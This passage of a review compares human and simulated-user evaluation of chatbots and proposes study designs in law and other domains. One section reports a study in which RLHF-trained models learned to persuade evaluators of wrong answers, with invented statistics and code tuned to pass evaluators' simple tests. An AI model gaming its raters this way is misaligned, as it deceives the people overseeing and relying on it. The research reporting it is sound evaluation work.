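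A separate study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), supports this concern. The researchers read 45 failed retail conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They judged the customer alone to be at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore spend more time on the agent's own errors and less on helping it handle confused customers.

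The automatic check also disagreed with the customers. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, people said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. They judged 33% of the conversations that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. So people were no more likely to report success in conversations that passed the check than in those that failed it.

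Correct refusals may account for some of this. If a customer wants a refund that the policy forbids, an agent can pass by explaining the rule and changing nothing, even though the customer gets no refund. The check passed 81% of the conversations in which people said that policy had prevented success. In other cases, either the customer or the check could be wrong. A customer may not notice that her refund went to the wrong card, or the check may reject a solution that the customer was happy with.

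A language model's survey answers were no substitute for the customers' own. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its scores were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's length for how human-like the agent was, and by 18% of the scale's length overall. However, it was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as complete.

### Results for different customers

Seshadri and colleagues first tested whether the choice of simulator affected the agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a nine-point gap between their scores may be due to the simulators rather than the agents.

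The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 percentage points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

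Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks on which the agent had succeeded in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of five simulated runs, so the simulated average was 50% by design. That nearly matched the agent's success rate with the speakers of Standard American English, but was about 11 points higher than its rate with the speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single simulated score would not have shown this difference between the two groups.

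The paper also reports that simulators underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, where it never succeeded with a simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this gap is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were likely easier than they looked. On moderately difficult tasks, simulators overestimated the agent, which succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but only 39.0% of conversations with people. Chance explains this gap less easily, but each difficulty level had only three tasks.

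### Simulated patients and students

Bean and colleagues also ran a simulated version of the Oxford medical trial, in which language models played the patient in 300 conversations covering the same ten scenarios and three chatbots. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for people, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5%. The chatbots alone averaged 56% on choosing an action, so adding a simulated patient gave almost the same result as a static test.

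The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 scenario-chatbot combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. To test whether they could still predict which scenarios people would find hard, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the simulated patients' scores to those of real people. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming a condition. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they don't show that the simulation is reliable.

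Chang and colleagues got better results by training a simulator on real conversations. They trained GPT-4o to reproduce what participants wrote at each point in the conversations about 237 of the ChatBench questions, then tested it on the remaining questions. The table gives the question-by-question correlation between each method's accuracy and the accuracy of people using the chatbot.

| Method of predicting people's accuracy | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
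|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator predicted people's results less well than a static test did. It couldn't reproduce human mistakes, which gave far too many questions perfect scores. Training clearly helped, but with Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than the static test. Its training data came from people answering similar questions with the same two chatbots, so it is unknown how well it would predict results in a new subject or with a new chatbot, where a simulator would save the most work.

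### The best evidence for simulators

Dou and colleagues make the strongest case that simulators can work. They collected 909 conversations in which people got mathematics tutoring or help with a document from one of nine models and then rated it. For each conversation, they built a simulated user with a profile of the real one, including the person's message length and way of giving feedback. In tutoring, people averaged 16 words per message. A simulator averaged about 90 without a profile and about 24 with one.

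The profiles raised the correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. These correlations compare averages for 27 groups, such as one model's conversations about problems of one difficulty level. They are high enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they give little information about individual users. In 35% of cases where two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model, only one reached the right answer.

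Dou and colleagues also extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. This gave the simulator information that researchers wouldn't have before a real study. Researchers can reuse old profiles to test new models, as Dou and colleagues did with 18 models, but those results depend on people treating the new models much as they treated the old ones.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the full range of real and simulated users' behavior, instead of averages, in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when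 two distributions are identical, to measure how differently real and simulated users were spread across the clusters.

For coding, the divergence was 0.03 between two sets of real users and about 0.25 for the closest simulators, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For writing, most simulators were above 0.45. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some realistic behavior, such as rejecting a proposed solution, but it did not reproduce terse, commanding messages and added too many thanks and greetings. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), by Wang, Geng and colleagues, found that in planning tasks such as organizing a trip, people tended to work step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start.

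Simulator rankings don't carry over well from one study to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations but among the weaker simulators on τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, was close to the best in coding but came last of 31 on τ-bench. The studies measure different things, but developers evidently can't assume that a simulator that did well in one domain will do well in another.

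### Confirming results with fewer people

Zhou and colleagues still recommend using simulators for fast, repeatable comparisons of many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Researchers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. Using several simulators can help show that a result doesn't depend on one model. But Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave much like one another, so they may all share the same errors. Mixing simulators that behave differently brought the combined behavior somewhat closer to that of real users.

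The number of human conversations a study needs depends on how small a difference between agents it has to detect. Suppose one agent succeeds with 64% of people and another with 44%. By the approximation used for the laboratory trial, about 95 conversations per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $6 per conversation, testing both agents would cost a little over $1,100. If the second agent succeeded with 60% of people instead, the study would need about 2,300 conversations per agent and cost nearly $28,000. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat.

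A small human study can therefore show that a simulator is badly wrong about which agent is better, but it can't determine which of two similarly performing agents is better. It also can't show whether an agent serves some groups of customers worse than others unless it includes enough people from each group. Seshadri and colleagues found their 11-point gap with about 40 people in most groups, each doing four tasks.

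## Which properties of a domain make interactive evaluation reliable

In the customer service trials, customers often thought an agent had succeeded when it had failed the software check. In mathematics, participants accepted false proofs, and in medicine they left out symptoms that would have changed the answer. These failures have different causes, and six properties of a domain help predict which will occur.

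Most of the six properties affect validity more than reliability in the strict sense. The most useful is having an answer key, because researchers can then score what participants achieved without needing them to be good judges of the model.

### Eleven cases compared

In the table, "facts" are the details a model needs to answer well, and the last column compares the model's ability at the task with the participant's.

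| Case | Answer key | Checking an answer | Result available | Who has the facts | Same aims? | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs (CheckMate) | None used | Expensive | When someone checks | Participant | Mostly | Varied |
| Mathematics and physics (ChatBench, GPT-4o) | Yes | Moderate | Immediately | Participant | Yes | Stronger |
| Moral scenarios (ChatBench, GPT-4o) | Majority opinion | Hardly possible | Immediately | Participant | Not always | About equal |
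| Open requests (Arena) | Rarely | Varies by topic | Rarely recorded | User | No | Not measured |
| Programming | Hidden tests or review | Cheap to run, expensive to review | Minutes to months | Developer and existing code | Mostly | Varied |
| Medical advice (Oxford) | Doctors' agreed answers | Expensive | Immediately in role-play | Patient | Mostly | Stronger |
| Financial advice | Only for some choices | Expensive | Often years | Investor | No | Not measured |
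| Political persuasion | For facts, not opinions | Expensive | Immediately for attitudes | Public sources | No | Stronger than debaters |
| Tutoring (Turkey) | Marking scheme | Cheap for answers, not for learning | Minutes | Model already had the problem | Marks or learning | Stronger |
| Laboratory work | Inspection of samples | Failures often visible | Weeks | Participant at the bench | Yes | Not measured |
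| Customer service | Final database | Moderate | End of conversation | Customer and company | Customer and company may differ | Not comparable |

Several cells contain two answers because a domain is rarely a single task.

### When human judgement deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the available cues predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had long documented errors of intuition and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure.

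Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock traders fail the first condition, because a share's price probably already reflects any public information that could predict it.

A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether her judgment is reliable. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

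Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how competent experts are partly because they had studied different tasks. Those who found flawed judgement had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while those who found skill had studied fields such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau's review found real expertise among mathematicians, accountants and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for people who are skilled at only some of the tasks in their job, such as an auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at spotting fraud.

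This helps explain how CheckMate's participants could give full marks to false proofs even though mathematicians are on the list of good judges. Some were working on theorems they couldn't have proved themselves. Fluent machine-written proofs were also new in April 2023, so even the professors had little practice at finding errors in them.

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) treats predictability and feedback as separate requirements. Weather forecasters have both, and in one study it rained on 90% of the occasions when they had forecast a 90% chance of rain. Emergency doctors work with fairly predictable illnesses but often don't learn what happened to a patient later. Many chatbot users are in a similar position, because a right answer exists but they never find out what it was.

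### Whether an answer key exists

Without an answer key, researchers can't measure whether people got the right answer and have to rely on third-party ratings. ChatBench had a key, and its participants did worse with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did alone. Researchers could not have learned this from the participants' opinions of the chatbot.

An answer key is needed to measure accuracy but not to measure changes of opinion. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best example, because a control group let them measure those changes without deciding which opinion was correct. An answer key can also be doubtful, as with ChatBench's moral scenarios.

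Where no answer key exists, researchers can still test whether raters give similar marks to similar cases and different marks to different ones. Consistency can make judgements more accurate. In an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same profile. But consistency is no substitute for accuracy, since, as Larrick and Feiler point out, an astrologer can reason consistently about the stars without predicting anything.

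### Whether participants can check, and whether they do

When answers are hard to check, it is mainly first-person ratings that become less reliable, because a participant who can't check an answer has to rate how convincing it sounds. The laboratory trial supports this, since participants lost confidence in the AI as they saw their work fail.

Easy checks don't help if people don't make them. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half of the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got the puzzle wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

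Fluent mistakes also seem to have misled HALIE's crossword players, who could easily check answers too. Recording whether participants checked an answer is therefore safer than assuming they did because they could. CheckMate could record this with a button that opens a calculator or a textbook, and researchers could then compare the ratings of people who used it with those of people who didn't.

### How soon results appear

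In domains where results come slowly, such as long-term investing, a study may end before there are any outcomes to measure. First-person ratings are also less reliable in these domains, because users can't learn from their mistakes.

Even when results come quickly, evaluators need something to compare them with. The developers in METR's study soon knew how long each task had taken, but they still misjudged whether AI had helped because they had no such comparison. Larrick and Feiler describe the same problem in hiring, where a manager learns how the people she hired turned out but not how the rejected candidates would have done, so she can't tell whether her selection method works. A control group gives researchers this comparison, but chatbot users don't have one.

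Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. A chatbot's advice could similarly produce evidence that seems to confirm it. If the chatbot tells a user that a colleague dislikes her, she may act coldly towards him, get a cold reply and rate the advice as perceptive.

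### Who has the information

In the Oxford trial, missing details greatly reduced how often the models named a relevant illness. SymptomAI is a partial counterexample because its accuracy improved when the chatbot asked for the facts.

Missing information affects third-party ratings most. Suppose a rater reads a conversation in which a user reports a terrible headache and a stiff neck. Without the scenario, she can't know that the user failed to mention that the headache came on suddenly. She may then rate dangerous advice highly because it was reasonable given what the user wrote.

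Experts may also judge less well from text than in their usual work. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, because it drew their attention to features they might have missed. Experienced family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because it interfered with their own way of looking. A chat transcript, like the list, consists of facts that somebody else selected, so an expert's skill with patients doesn't guarantee the same skill at grading chats.

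### Whether users want the same thing

When people have different aims, the average rating depends on who took part. The rankings on Arena and in HUMAINE, for example, varied between groups of voters. Variation in aims is the property that most clearly affects reliability in the strict sense, because another sample of visitors could rank the models differently. HUMAINE still had a clear winner, so people with different tastes may agree on a model that is good enough.

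Giving everyone the same task removes most of the variation in their goals, but people still differ in other ways. On τ-bench, for example, results differed between speakers of different English dialects.

One person can also have two conflicting aims. A student wants to finish her homework tonight and to pass the exam in June. If she rates tutors tonight, she will probably favor one that gave her the answers. Researchers therefore need to decide which aim a score should represent before collecting it.

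### How able the model is compared with its judge

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences between these scores as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores.

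| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
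| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with a study that used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This skill would matter a great deal, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

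ChatBench fits the pattern in mathematics and physics, where only the stronger model did clearly better alone than with a person. The trial with medical students fits less well, because the students gained a great deal despite scoring poorly by themselves. A person's ability to recognize a good answer may matter more than how well they score alone.

Some of the loss in the meta-analysis may come from using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline, which makes the baseline slightly too high. If people, AI and the combination were all equally good, and each average had the sampling error of a group of 50 people, the combination would appear to lose by about 0.08, which is too small to explain the whole −0.23.

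The difference between choosing and creating is less certain. Vaccaro and colleagues had only 34 results for creative tasks. The average gain in those tasks was not significant, although it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Someone usually has to judge the quality of creative work, so some of the difference could come from how researchers scored it. The experiments also predate most of the chatbot studies, so the figures come largely from people who saw a prediction rather than had a conversation.

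A wide gap in ability can make every kind of rating unreliable, because neither participants nor outside readers can reliably judge work that is beyond them. Outcome measures are less affected but become harder to interpret. The joint score of 69% on hotel reviews, for example, was higher than people's 55% but lower than the AI's 73%, so whether it counts as a success depends on the comparison.

### When training makes the judge's job harder

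Developers also use human ratings to train models, which can make later ratings less trustworthy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce replies with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

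They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried one reward based on people's judgements of similar answers and another based on Arena votes. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The programmers could run the code, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

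| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. The trained models got better at defending wrong answers, for instance with invented statistics or more consistent arguments. In one example, a program the model wrote before training passed 58% of the hidden tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, the model wrote a program that passed only 27% of the hidden tests but all of the evaluator's.

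The time limit probably made the result for passages worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, and few people can read more than a quarter of that in three minutes. The training method also partly explains the programming result. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, and a model trained that way will do well on simple tests. They did show that this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with real evaluators' judgements, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. The Arena result is the most worrying because it used a real and popular source of ratings.

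These models had about seven billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, so the percentages are out of date. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments, training for persuasion didn't always reduce accuracy, but people were very poor at noticing newer models' false claims. So it is still unsafe to assume that raters who could judge last year's model can judge its successor. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models misled people far less, which is another advantage of domains with known correct answers.

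### Taking CheckMate apart

CheckMate is a good test of which methods carry over to other domains, because its developers designed it for reuse. Hiding the model's name and recording the conversation work anywhere that people chat with a model, although a patient or a client in a legal dispute has more to lose from publication than someone proving a theorem. Collins and colleagues stored no identifiers. Doing the same for patients and clients would protect them but prevent researchers from finding out later how their cases ended.

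The software makes it easy to replace the tasks, but getting new ones is harder. A mathematician can copy a theorem from a website, but an expert has to write a realistic medical or legal case, and others have to agree on the answer.

Two settings outside the task folder also need to change. The software prompted GPT-4 as "an assistant to a professional mathematician", which would not suit a chatbot advising tenants. It also limited each reply to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), so some participants had to ask the model to continue. In a domain where warnings often come at the end of a reply, cutting it short could be dangerous.

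The rating questions depend much more on the domain. Participants can rate correctness only if they can check it, and even in mathematics some couldn't. Experts may also have trouble imagining being a student. Larrick and Feiler explain that as a skill becomes automatic, experts lose track of its steps, so greater expertise can make someone a worse teacher. A professor may therefore judge what would help a beginner less accurately than a second-year student would.

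Scoring each reply separately works well for proofs, where a reader can often identify the incorrect line. It works badly when the main error is failing to ask a necessary question. For example, a chatbot might give four accurate replies about headaches without asking how the pain began. Each reply could get a high score for correctness even though the conversation as a whole failed.

### An adaptation to legal advice

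Suppose a law gives landlords 30 days to return a tenant's deposit or explain why they are keeping it. The 30 days start when the tenant moves out or sends her new address in writing, whichever is later. If the landlord misses the deadline, the tenant can claim double the deposit. Now suppose a tenant moves out on March 1 and sends her address on March 10. On April 5, the landlord writes that he is keeping $600 for repainting.

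The deadline is April 9, so the landlord is on time. But if the tenant doesn't mention when she sent her address, a chatbot will count from March 1, get a deadline of March 31, and wrongly tell her to claim double. The case is a good test of whether the chatbot asks for the missing date, since the answer depends on it.

To adapt CheckMate, researchers would first collect perhaps 20 such cases and have three lawyers answer each independently. They would drop cases on which the lawyers disagree, or analyze them separately. The questions should be about what the law requires, not what a court would decide. Court judges are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, but *Expertise of Court Judges* (Dalgleish and a coauthor, 2010) argues that researchers should assess experts on the specific tasks they perform, not on general traits. Lawyers can probably calculate a deadline reliably even if they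 can't predict whether a judge will believe the tenant.

The participants would be renters with no legal training. They would get the lease and the letters rather than a summary, so they would have to find the relevant dates themselves. The software would randomly assign each participant to one of two unnamed models or to a control group that uses an ordinary search engine. The models would receive only what participants type or paste.

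Before rating anything, the participant would write down what she would do next, by what date, and how much money she could claim. Researchers would score this against the lawyers' answer and count harmful errors separately, since missing a real deadline is worse than sending an unnecessary letter. The answer key also has to allow for different aims, because one tenant may want every dollar while another would give up $600 to keep a good reference from her landlord. Participants would therefore state their aim first, and the lawyers would accept any lawful action that serves it.

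Two lawyers would use CheckMate's correctness scale to rate the whole conversation, with the case file in front of them. Comparing their ratings would also show how far they agree, which CheckMate could not measure. The tenant would rate only what she can judge, such as whether she understood the advice and felt able to act on it.

Finally, researchers would give each model the complete file. If the model alone found the right answer in 90% of cases but only 60% of its users did, researchers could tell from the traces whether the model lacked a fact or the user ignored good advice. Detecting a rise from 50% correct in the control group to 65% with a model would take about 170 people per group, by the approximation used for the laboratory trial.

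This design would work for questions about deposits, deadlines and other matters with settled rules. It would work much less well for a custody dispute, where lawyers may disagree, the outcome could take a year, and the parents want different things.

### An experiment to separate domain from design

The cases differ in much more than their domain, which is the main weakness of the comparison. In CheckMate, unpaid mathematicians rated models from 2023. In the Oxford trial, paid members of the public made decisions with models from 2024, and τ-bench's human customers talked to GPT-5.2. If ratings look worse in one domain than in another, the reason could be the participants, the model, the payment or the questions. With eleven cases and six properties, many explanations would fit the table equally well.

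ChatBench comes closest to solving this because it used the same software, models and recruitment for every subject area. But the subject areas still differed in several properties at once. For example, the moral scenarios had a less objective answer key, and people were also more confident about them.

A stronger experiment would change the properties directly within each domain. Researchers could choose four domains with answer keys, such as mathematics, programming, law and medicine, and use pilot tests to pick tasks on which people alone and models alone score about the same in each. They would then randomly vary three things:

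- whether participants have a tool for checking answers, such as a calculator, a test program or an official guide
- whether they learn the correct answer after each task
- whether the software sends the model the full case or only what the participant types

Participants would all come from the same pool, use one of the same two models through the same interface, and receive the same pay. For every conversation, the researchers would collect a first-person rating, a third-party rating and a score against the answer key. They would mainly test how well the two ratings predict the score. If a checking tool improved the accuracy of participants' ratings about as much in law as in mathematics, checkability would explain that accuracy better than the domain would. If large differences between domains remained after researchers equalized all three conditions, some other property of the domains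 would have to explain them.

The three choices give eight conditions, or 32 across four domains. With 50 people in each, the study would need 1,600 participants. It would have a good chance of detecting any one change that shifted the share of correct answers by seven percentage points. But for the study to detect that a change had a different effect in law than in mathematics, the two effects would have to differ by about 20 points. Having each person do several tasks would let the study detect somewhat smaller differences.

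Even a study of this size would leave out politics, taste and most long-term investing, because it needs known correct answers to check the ratings against. In those domains, researchers can still vary who takes part and what the participants know, but they can't find out whether the ratings are right.
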